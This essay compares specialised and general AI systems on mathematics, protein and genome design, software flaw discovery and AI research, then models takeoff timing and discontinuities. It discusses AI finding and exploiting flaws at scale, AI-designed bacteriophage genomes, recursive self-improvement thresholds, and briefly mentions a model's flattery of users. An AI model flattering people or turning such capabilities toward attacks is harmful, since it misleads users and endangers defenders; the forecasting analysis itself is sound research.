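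OpenAI and the biotech company Retro Biosciences turned a general model into a specialised one. They took a small model related to GPT-4o, trained it further on protein data and had it redesign proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. In laboratory tests, the new versions raised markers of that change more than 50-fold compared with the natural proteins. This suggests that AI companies could close some of the gap with specialised systems in biology by training on the right data, and that those systems lead partly because the companies mostly haven't done so.

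Specialised models also lead at writing DNA. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code, and its developers excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants. In September 2025 researchers reported using Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. Of about 300 designs, 16 worked. This is evidence for the worry that narrow tools could design dangerous organisms. But the researchers started from a small, very well-studied virus, filtered the designs with other software, and built and tested them, so most of the stages around the design still needed experts and a laboratory.

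These biological comparisons are from 2025, and general models have improved a lot since, probably most at planning experiments and operating the specialised programs. In late 2026, there is still good reason for a general model to use a specialised program to predict a shape or propose a sequence.

### Finding flaws in software

People built programs to find software flaws automatically long before they had language models. In 2016 DARPA ran a contest between fully automatic systems that had to find and fix flaws in one another's software. The winner, Mayhem, contained no language model, so its performance shows roughly how far hand-built methods had got by themselves. It then played against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and came last.

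DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, allowed language models. Organisers planted flaws in real open-source software, and the teams' systems had to find and repair them without human help. DARPA (2024) reported that in the August 2024 semifinal, the systems together found 22 planted flaws and patched 15. They also found one flaw in the database program SQLite that nobody had planted.

The final a year later went much better. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the results for the seven finalists, after a correction to the number of planted flaws:

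| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The totals combine what every team found, so no single system achieved them. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and a successful task cost about $152, which is cheap compared with what companies pay people for the same work.

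These systems are hard to classify as specialised or general. The programme manager, Andrew Carney, told Cybersecurity Dive that the teams had combined language models with traditional ways of analysing programs, both by running them and by examining the code. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending on computing at $359,000, of which $82,000, a little under a quarter, went on language models. The systems used these models heavily, querying them 1.9 million times, and the spending figures don't show which part did the difficult reasoning. The improvement between the two rounds doesn't show this either, because the teams had a year to refine their engineering while the models also got better.

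In April 2026 attention shifted to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a general model that is extremely good at security. Magonia's *Why a Decade of Writing Detection Logic Makes the Mythos Exploit Numbers*, a security company's blog post that calls Mythos a "cybersecurity model", says it found thousands of flaws and that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, regards the findings as legitimate. Mogull (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here*, uses the word "Vulnpocalypse" for what might follow, when language models find and exploit unknown flaws faster than people can fix them.

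Others in the industry were less alarmed. *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* (Elze, 2026) agreed that Mythos was very good at finding bugs, but complained that people were forgetting how attackers actually get into organisations. The Magonia post argued that defenders don't need a separate alarm for every flaw, so thousands of new flaws don't require thousands of new defences.

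The figures since then partly support both sides. The security firm VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 flaws recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and credits AI with most of the increase. Attackers have exploited about 1.4% of them, about the same share as before, but if that share holds, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. Repairs are also lagging. In Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the people responsible.

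Mythos arrived about eight months after DARPA's final. I wouldn't read much into the exact number, because a contest with planted flaws and a few hours of computing is very different from a months-long search through the world's software. Nobody seems to have run both systems on the same test. But the systems in DARPA's final found 18 real flaws and Mythos found thousands, so general models almost certainly lead.

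### When general models overtake

General models have quickly overtaken specialised systems in fields where people write the work down in words or code, a computer can easily check the answer, and AI companies badly want the skill. Olympiad mathematics, solving open mathematical problems and finding software flaws meet all three conditions. Predicting protein structure doesn't meet the first two. Chess lacks only the third, because AI companies have little use for the skill.

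This is a small sample. It also doesn't separate the effect of companies' effort from how tractable the tasks were, since companies put the most effort into tasks where it was most likely to succeed. Specialised systems might lead on proteins only because companies have spent less on protein data than on code. The work with Retro Biosciences is some evidence for this, but it was one project on a few proteins.

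The length of a lead also depends on what counts as a specialised system. AlphaProof contained a language model, and so did the systems in DARPA's final. If those count as general models with added tools, purely engineered systems never led by much at Olympiad problems or modern software flaws, and their leads ended before 2024. If they count as specialised, then perhaps Gemini in 2025 should too, given its extra training and the tips it received. A reasonable test is to remove a component and see what the system can still do. Google DeepMind more or less did this at the Olympiad, where Gemini scored higher without Lean and formal search than AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had with them. Without AlphaFold, GPT-4o's team of agents would still have had a good plan, but it could not have predicted whether a design would bind.

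The general model's share of the work has grown in all these combinations. In 2024, people translated the problems, chose the tools and decided what to do with the results. By late 2026, a general model could often do all three. The specialised system is still used, but it increasingly looks like a tool for the general model.

### Whether a narrow system reached a decisive task first

As far as public evidence shows, no narrow system has become superhuman at a decisive task before general models did. AlphaFold comes closest to the pattern the argument predicts, since it was a narrow system with plenty of built-in structure that suddenly moved far ahead of everything else. But predicting protein shapes turned out not to be decisive. Models that design biological sequences are closer to a dangerous skill and may still reach it before general models do, though a general model or a team of experts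 would probably do the rest of the work.

AI now finds software flaws at a superhuman level, at least in volume, and of its superhuman skills this is the one that could most plausibly be decisive. General models reached that level, and so far no catastrophe has resulted. Transformer predicted that the danger would come from uneven ability, and Mythos fits that prediction fairly well. But some of Transformer's examples of narrow danger, such as the flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o, also come from general models. A dangerous skill is a concern whichever kind of system has it, but the kind of system matters a great deal for which arrives first.

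AI's mathematical ability is extraordinary but has so far changed little outside mathematics. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results, but was sure that some would come once people understood the ideas. Proving theorems could still become decisive indirectly, if it broke the encryption that everyone relies on or led to much better ways of training AI. In that case, general models would have reached a decisive capability before specialised systems did.

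The table uses the dates of public results, and companies often have stronger systems before they announce them.

| Task | Specialised system and its engineered parts | Its result | General models' result | Length of specialised lead | Leader in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olympiad mathematics | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2: formal language, search, geometry rules | 28 of 42, July 2024 | 35 of 42, July 2025; 42 of 42, July 2026 | 12 months, or 18 from the first AlphaGeometry | General models, level with at least one specialist |
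| Open problems in mathematics | AlphaTensor: search for ways to multiply grids | 47 multiplications instead of 49, 2022 | 372 full or partial results, October 2026; Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | About 4 years, on a few narrow problems | General models, with Lean as the checker |
| Protein structure | AlphaFold 2 and 3: comparison with related proteins, built-in geometry (mostly in AlphaFold 2) | 92.4 of 100, 2020 | No comparable score | 6 years so far | Probably specialised systems |
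| Biological design | Evo models: little built-in biology, but specialised data and filters | 16 working virus genomes from about 300 designs, 2025 | 2 improved nanobodies from 92 designs, using specialised tools, 2025 | Not over | Probably specialised systems, often with a general model in charge |
| Software flaws | AI Cyber Challenge systems: program analysis combined with language models | 54 of 63 planted flaws and 18 real ones, August 2025 | Thousands of real flaws, from April 2026 | About 8 months at most, with no shared test | General models |

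## Whether AI research is itself a narrow task

Building better AI is the task that matters most for takeoff. If it is a narrow task, a system with few other skills could start recursive improvement while general AI was still far off.

A commenter on a 2021 discussion between Christiano, Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, suggested that designing AI may itself be a fairly narrow task. Christiano had argued that AI would get better at AI research gradually, as it does at other tasks. The commenter replied that progress on a single task usually comes in bursts and looks smooth only when averaged over thousands of tasks, as in the figures for world output. AI could therefore improve suddenly at designing AI while world output barely moved. The commenter also thought that only the last step, from nearly human to clearly superhuman, matters much for humanity's future, and that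 developers were nowhere near getting the most out of their hardware. The commenter thought any two of these three claims, if true, would be enough for a fast takeoff with little warning.

Some people hope that AI research is a narrow task, because a narrow system might be easier to keep safe. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak on Windows on Theory, describes a plan based on this hope. Developers would build an AI expert at AI research, have it work out how to make AI reliably do what people want, and only then release a general system.

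Barak doubts that the plan will work. AI's abilities are uneven and many companies are competing, so he expects powerful agents to be in wide use by the time an AI can do expert AI research. This looks right so far, since companies were selling agents that do a day's programming before any AI could do the whole job of an AI researcher. He also thinks safety will come from many layers of protection built over years, not from a single brilliant idea. And an automated researcher would have to browse the web, use data from many sources and import other people's software, all of which give attackers a way in. Barak makes this last point about security, but it also suggests that AI research is a broader task than it sounds.

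### The parts of AI research

Some parts of AI research are much narrower than others.

| Part of the work | How clear the feedback is | How well AI does it in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing code | Clear on whether the code works, less so on whether anyone needed it | Writes most of it, at about human quality |
| Running experiments | Clear once someone has fixed the goal and the measure | Superhuman on some small, well-defined experiments |
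| Choosing problems | Vague, and often months late | Improving, but usually worse than a good researcher |
| Judging results | Quick when there is a score, but the score can mislead | Finds many errors; people still decide what to trust |
| Obtaining computing power | Clear but slow | Gets more out of existing chips; people still raise the money and build the data centres |

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Claude can also handle less clearly defined tasks. When a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude tested one setting at a time and found the cause in about two hours,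 which would normally have taken a person two to three days.

Anthropic tests each new model's ability to do experiments with the same task, speeding up a program that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The starting program leaves a lot of room for improvement, so these results don't measure how much Claude could speed up the training of a full-size model.

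Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the question and written the scoring rule. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. So a research project can become a fairly narrow task once someone decides what to measure, and a system can then do very well on that measure without solving the problem people cared about.

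Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred the best model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

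People also still decide which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Claude helps with the checking. Anthropic estimates that if Claude had reviewed every change to the company's code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the Claude website.

Of the five parts, computing power looks least like a game that a program could practise, because it depends on things outside the laboratory, such as chip factories and electricity grids. The feedback is clear, since a company either has the chips or doesn't, but each attempt to get more can take years and needs the cooperation of suppliers and governments.

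The division of labour was much the same in autumn 2026, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's research from the inside. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that AI working without human help could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers told METR they saw "signs of life", which suggested this could change soon.

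### Narrow searches for better AI

For about a decade, people have used specialised systems to automate single parts of AI design. Neural architecture search trains many network layouts and uses their scores to choose which to try next. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google used 800 graphics chips to test 12,800 layouts, and cut the error rate on a standard set of small images from 3.74% to 3.65%. The following year a similar search found a design that beat the best human one on a larger image test by 1.2 percentage points, with 28% less computation. The Evolved Transformer, found by a 2019 search, matched the original transformer's translation quality with about 38% fewer parameters (the numbers a network learns in training).

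The gains from automated network design didn't lead to recursive improvement, because a program that finds a better image network doesn't get better at searching. People also had to define the range of layouts the program could choose from. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that picking layouts at random from such a range could do about as well as some of the leading search methods, which suggests much of the success came from how people defined the range.

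AlphaTensor, DeepMind's 2022 system for finding faster ways to multiply grids of numbers, was more directly connected to AI, since neural networks spend most of their computing time on such multiplications. It treats the problem as a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional table of numbers that represents the calculation. Each move subtracts a simpler table, which stands for one multiplication of two numbers, and the aim is to get every number in the table to zero in as few moves as possible. When DeepMind rewarded AlphaTensor for speed on particular chips, the system found methods for large grids that ran 10 to 20% faster than the usual ones.

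AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, puts a general model inside an engineered search. Gemini generates changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the system keeps the best versions as starting points for the next round. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, down from 49 for the best method known since 1969. It also improved the software that assigns jobs to Google's computers, freeing 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide.

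AlphaEvolve made one operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. A 23% speed-up saves a little under a fifth of an operation's time, so this one must have taken up only about 5% of the total. This is recursive improvement in the literal sense, since a model sped up the training of its successors, but saving 1% of training time won't cause an abrupt takeoff.

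All these searches depend on an automatic score. They can improve a layout, a multiplication method or scheduling software because a computer can test thousands of versions cheaply. Training a leading model takes months and costs a great deal of money, so nobody can search through thousands of fully trained models.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

General models seem to have had a much larger effect. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR estimates that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

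In AI Impacts' terms, this is a rise in the growth rate rather than a jump in level. After a year at 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic's models are about 0.9 years ahead of their old trend, whereas AlphaGo in 2015 was six or seven years ahead of the trend for Go programs.

Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of doing the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Models also score close to the maximum on many of the tests, and the tests cover well-specified tasks, so progress on messier work could be slower.

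The scores are only weak evidence that AI research comes in bursts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single step up at Mythos, with no change in the rate before or after it. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes a single step much less plausible and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A burst in the underlying research could still produce these scores if it reached the models gradually.

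METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) derives the same figure from METR's estimates. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. It is less sure about the 80%, and thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

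People's estimates of how much AI helps them are higher. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent said Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but said the value of their work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times. There are good reasons to discount such answers. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

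Outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, which is the most important claim for takeoff and the one for which the public has the least evidence.

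*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy sets a formal threshold for this kind of acceleration, which can be reached in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, which the policy defines as two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

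On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't seem to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current models. The statements are compatible because the second is about where the research is heading, not about a single model. But Zinner notes that Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them or when.

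Others think the company may have crossed the threshold earlier. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, concludes from METR's public findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes it as plausible that the mid-July models had crossed it. According to Zinner, Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97 at that time, but most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

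Anthropic also admitted to investors that it had failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it happened. If the company with the best data can miss one, outsiders probably can't count on much warning.

### How far the slow parts hold back the rest

Speeding up one part of a job helps only until the other parts take up most of the time. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

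overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI speeds up 80 days of the work tenfold. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 don't change, so the project takes 28 days, a speedup of about 3.6 times. If AI speeds up only half of the work tenfold, the project takes 55 days, a speedup of about 1.8 times.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share goes ten times as fast | Overall speed-up if that share takes no time at all |
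| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

METR's estimate of a 1.7-fold overall speed-up is consistent with this. AI would produce that speed-up if it made a little under half of the work ten times as fast and left the rest unchanged. This would also explain how Claude can be superhuman at some experiments without transforming the pace of research as a whole.

Anthropic has already run into such limits. As Claude wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck, and staff now have far more ideas for projects than they can pursue.

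Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, argue that developers should plan for people to stay involved in AI research. They observe that the biggest advances in AI have combined a new method with new data, as when researchers trained a new kind of neural network on ImageNet, a newly assembled collection of labelled pictures. Each advance came after many smaller results and dead ends, and took much more than coding. Because people and AI are still good at different things, Weston and Foerster expect a partnership to find the next such advance sooner and more safely than AI working alone. They still expect AI to surpass people at research eventually, and recommend collaboration as the way to get there.

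The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that improvements get harder to find as a field advances. Keeping up the usual rate of progress in computer chips, for example, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He adds that one hard-to-improve component can hold back a whole system, and that physics will eventually limit the hardware. Even rapid growth in computing power may not produce rapid growth in intelligence. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, each doubling of computing power has brought roughly the same improvement in performance.

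Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, accepts that ideas get harder to find but asks whether AI could supply researchers faster than the difficulty grows. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) use a number *r*, which is how many times software doubles in efficiency each time total research effort doubles. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Once AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency therefore takes this many times as long as the one before:

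2^(1/*r* − 1)

If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last, so progress keeps speeding up until it approaches some limit. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes about 19% longer, and progress slows down. A later Forethought paper used values from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle, so on these estimates progress could either speed up or slow down.

The 18-fold rise in chip researchers is less reassuring than it looks, because people had to train and hire those researchers over decades. A company that has automated research can add copies of its AI researchers as fast as it can get the computing power to run them.

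But AI researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and copying the researchers doesn't provide more of it. Davidson answers that better researchers would get more out of each experiment by choosing it more carefully, running it at a smaller scale and stopping it early if it was failing. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from leading AI companies to try to estimate how well extra research work can make up for a shortage of computing power. In one version of their model it could make up for the shortage quite easily, but in another, which allowed for the growing size of the experiments that matter, it hardly could at all. The answer could determine whether full automation makes research a few times faster or far faster than that.

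Bottlenecks exist now, but they have been moving. A few years ago people had to write all the code. Now they struggle to review it, and Claude does some of the reviewing. Amdahl's law assumes that the slow share of the work stays fixed, but Claude's improvement at choosing the next step suggests that it won't. Computing power looks like the bottleneck most likely to last, because AI can use chips more efficiently but can't quickly build factories to make more.

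### General models, trained hardest on code

The systems now speeding up AI research are general models. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but the company also sells it for many kinds of office work.

Training still makes these models uneven. AI companies put much effort into programming, which helps explain why Claude Opus 4.5 programmed so well and played chess so badly. But an uneven general system differs from a narrow one. Claude could debug the crashed training jobs only because it could also understand a vague request, search unfamiliar records and form theories about what had gone wrong.

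Gemini matters more to AlphaEvolve than the search procedure does. Gemini could still suggest improvements to a program without the search, though probably worse ones, whereas the search would have nothing to test without Gemini or some other source of suggestions. The older systems that worked without a general model improved only individual components.

Someone could still try to build a narrow AI researcher, perhaps by training a small model only on code and records of experiments. It might be cheaper to run than a general model and do well at the parts of the job that have a clear score. But it would probably need people or a general model to choose its problems and judge its results, and general models are already available to do that.

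The 2021 commenter was right that AI research can speed up well before the economy does. AI progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace while world output still grows at its usual rate. But the commenter was probably wrong that a specialist AI could do AI research, which as a whole has not turned out to be narrow enough.

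## How the order of arrival changes takeoff timing

A specialised system that can't do AI research could still be the first AI to do great harm. That possibility brings the expected date of danger forward, even if a general AI is more likely to be first. Three simple models help explain how the order of arrival affects that date, the speed of progress and how smooth progress looks. Their numbers are illustrations chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not forecasts.

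### Two routes to danger

Suppose that general AI, if it isn't dangerous yet, becomes dangerous at a constant rate of 10% a year. The median wait is then about 6.9 years. Now add an independent narrow route with a rate of 3% a year. Danger arrives as soon as either route gets there, so the rates add up:

median wait = ln 2 ÷ (general rate + narrow rate) = 0.693 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 5.3 years

The narrow system comes first only 3 times in 13 (23%), but this route still shortens the time people have to prepare by about a year and a half.

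In practice the routes aren't independent, because they share ideas and compete for money, chips and researchers. The transformer contributed to both language models and AlphaFold 2. If one insight makes a dangerous narrow system and a dangerous general one possible at the same time, the narrow route adds nothing to the risk from that insight. Resources that go to a narrow project aren't available for general AI, so faster progress on the narrow route may slow the general one. But a spectacular narrow success could also attract investors to the whole field and speed up both.

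The general rate is also unlikely to stay constant while general models are improving quickly. The table shows what happens when each assumption changes.

| Assumption | Median wait until danger | Chance that the narrow system comes first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General route only, at 10% a year | 6.9 years | None |
| Independent narrow route at 3% | 5.3 years | 23% |
| Same totals, but 2 of the 3 points come from insights that deliver both systems at once | 6.3 years | 9%, with an 18% chance of a tie |
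| The narrow route takes its 3 points from the general one, leaving 7% | 6.9 years | 30% |
| Independent routes, but the general rate doubles every two years | 3.2 years | 10% |

The last row probably best describes late 2026. General models have been improving fast, so a narrow route with a steady 3% chance has little time to succeed first. It shortens the wait only from 3.5 to 3.2 years.

The rest of the timetable also depends on what the narrow system does. A weapon-design program would leave the general rate roughly unchanged, unless a disaster led governments to restrict AI. A program that greatly improved AI design might raise the general rate from 10% to 30%, which would cut the remaining median wait from 6.9 years to 2.3. But AI research is too broad for such a program to do alone, so the real effect would probably be smaller.

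### When general ability overtakes narrow methods

In 2014 Bostrom described how a general system could seem to improve suddenly without any jump in its abilities. Imagine an AI with two parts, one that uses special methods for each kind of problem and one that reasons about anything. It always uses the better answer:

performance = the higher of (narrow methods, general reasoning)

Improving the general part of the system doesn't change the results while that part is worse than the narrow methods. Once it overtakes them, the whole system improves as fast as the general part does, even though nobody is working harder on it.

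Suppose narrow methods start at 20 and improve by 10% a year, while general reasoning starts at 1 and doubles every year. General reasoning catches up after about five years. The last column gives the growth of a system that can add the two abilities together, as a language model partly does when it uses a specialised tool.

| Year | Narrow methods | General reasoning | Better of the two | Growth of the better one over the past year | Growth if the abilities add |
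| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 1 | 20 | | |
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 27 | 10% | 23% |
| 4 | 29 | 16 | 29 | 10% | 31% |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 10% | 42% |
| 6 | 35 | 64 | 64 | 99% | 55% |
| 7 | 39 | 128 | 128 | 100% | 68% |

Growth rises from 10% a year to 100%, with no jump in the level itself. Someone who tests the best system only once a year could easily mistake this for a jump. In year 6 the score is 64, compared with 35 on the old trend, and the difference is worth about six years of progress at the old rate. If the tests were two years apart, it would be worth more than twelve. If the two abilities add, growth speeds up over several years, which gives people more warning.

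Even a big lead for the narrow methods would delay the crossing only a little. If they started at 200 instead of 20, it would come less than four years later.

Similar crossings have happened in other technologies. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how planes overtook ships as the fastest way across the Atlantic. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest ocean liners a few years later. If it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But planes couldn't fly the necessary 1,600 miles nonstop until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the liners, so years of gradual improvement in their speed showed up in the transatlantic record as a single jump.

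The first intercontinental missile did the same to planes in 1957, cutting the shortest time for sending a weapon between Moscow and New York from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes. The jump had to be large, because a missile that coasts most of the way can't get that far unless it travels extremely fast. But Grace points out that rockets were gaining speed more quickly than planes were, so anyone who followed both trends could have predicted what would happen once a rocket could cross an ocean.

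AI has a similar problem with range. A model that fails at one essential step of a long job may be useless for the whole job, however fast it does the other steps. Once it can do that step, it can do the whole job faster than any person could.

Thorstad objects that Bostrom gives no evidence that general reasoning will take over in this way and lead to an intelligence explosion. That was a fair criticism of the original argument. General models have since overtaken specialised ones at Olympiad mathematics and probably at finding software flaws, so there is now some evidence for the first part of Bostrom's claim. There is much less evidence for an intelligence explosion, because a system can become the best at many tasks and still be limited in its ability to improve itself.

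### Averages over many fields

Progress in a single field can be very uneven even when progress overall is smooth. Suppose there are 100 equally important fields, and that in each one the yearly gain typically differs from its average by 20 points. If the ups and downs are independent, good years in some fields cancel out bad years in others. The average over all 100 fields then varies by only 2 points, a tenth as much as a single field. In general, for *n* fields:

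variability of the average ÷ variability of one field = √(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*) × *ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between any two fields. It is 0 if their ups and downs are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

| Correlation between fields | Variability of the average of 100 fields, compared with one field |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 71% |
| 1 | 100% |

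If each field has its own narrow system, an advance in protein design may do little for cryptography, and the correlation between progress in different fields could be close to zero. But if one general model does the work in every field, each new version can improve them all at once. The burst of results across mathematics in 2026 is an example, since the same few models were solving problems in largely unrelated areas. Even a modest correlation of 0.25 makes average progress across fields five times as variable as it would be if the fields were independent, and adding more fields hardly reduces that variability.

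General models remove one reason to expect smooth progress, but progress could still be smooth because companies can release many versions that are each only a little better than the last.

Steady average progress also doesn't rule out a sudden jump in a dangerous field. If a narrow system suddenly became superhuman at designing pathogens, world output and the average test score could look the same as they did the month before. If many narrow systems arrived first, they would make overall progress steadier than one general model would, but individual fields could still jump. A general model would connect the fields, so a jump in a dangerous one would be more likely to show up in others too.

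### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts thinks large discontinuities, in which one advance is worth many years of earlier progress, are rare in technology generally. It isn't convinced by any of the arguments that AI will be different, though it regards the question as open. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* looked for past discontinuities in 38 trends and found ten events that clearly produced at least a century's worth of progress on some measure.

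More than half of the trends had a discontinuity of at least ten years, but they were picked because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so the proportion among all technologies must be much lower.

Many of the ten events also mattered less than their size suggests. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its cargo holds. The Paris Gun, a German weapon of the First World War, fired shells about 25 miles high, when the previous record Grace found was about one mile, but it wasn't accurate enough to hit anything smaller than a city. Nuclear weapons are an exception. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They used a new source of energy and needed a critical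 mass of material to work at all, and the project that built them cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

Some of the jumps were the start of faster growth, as in the overtaking model. In 1987 researchers found a material that conducts electricity without resistance at over 90 kelvin, up from a record of around 30 a year earlier. Related materials raised the record to about 125 by 1988.

If Christiano is right that heavy investment uses up the easy improvements, this record is more reassuring about general AI than about narrow AI. Progress on a dangerous task that only a few laboratories work on could still jump, as it did in computer Go.

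AI Impacts also considers two arguments that bear on the order of arrival. One is that a machine's skills are uneven. To replace a person at a job, a machine has to be good enough at every part, and by then it will be much better than people at some parts. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough to drive everywhere, they may be far better than human drivers at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve abruptly when these cars become common.

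AI Impacts answers that this should happen whenever one kind of machine replaces another, yet big jumps are rare. People can also use a machine's strengths before it can replace them. Drivers used computers to navigate long before computers could drive. But this doesn't work for every strength. A driver can't use a computer's reaction time while still steering, and a scientist can't think at a computer's speed while still making all the decisions.

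The other argument is that smooth technical progress can cross a threshold where the payoff changes suddenly. For example, boats might improve a little every year until one can reach the next island. AI Impacts replies that if people know a threshold is valuable, they will spend heavily to reach it early, and the cost will use up much of the gain. Suppose guns become a hundred times more useful when their bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second. Manufacturers will be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much on a gun that can do it. Bullet speed may jump, but what a buyer gets for the money won't jump much. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, since their power for a given weight jumped but their power for a given cost may not have.

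The reply depends on people knowing where the threshold is and wanting to cross it. Gun buyers know what they want, but nobody knows exactly how good a cyberweapon has to be to overwhelm the world's defences. AI Impacts calls its argument theoretical and says it doesn't know how well the evidence supports it.

### While people fill the gaps

In a late 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo offered a different reason to expect few sudden changes in AI's effects. At every stage, people will do whatever AI still can't. Each new AI ability then adds to work that people were already managing without it, so it rarely causes a jump from no effect to a very large one. Ngo thought human culture was a sharper change because our ancestors had nobody to do what they couldn't yet do, and that they would have developed more gradually with another intelligent species to learn from.

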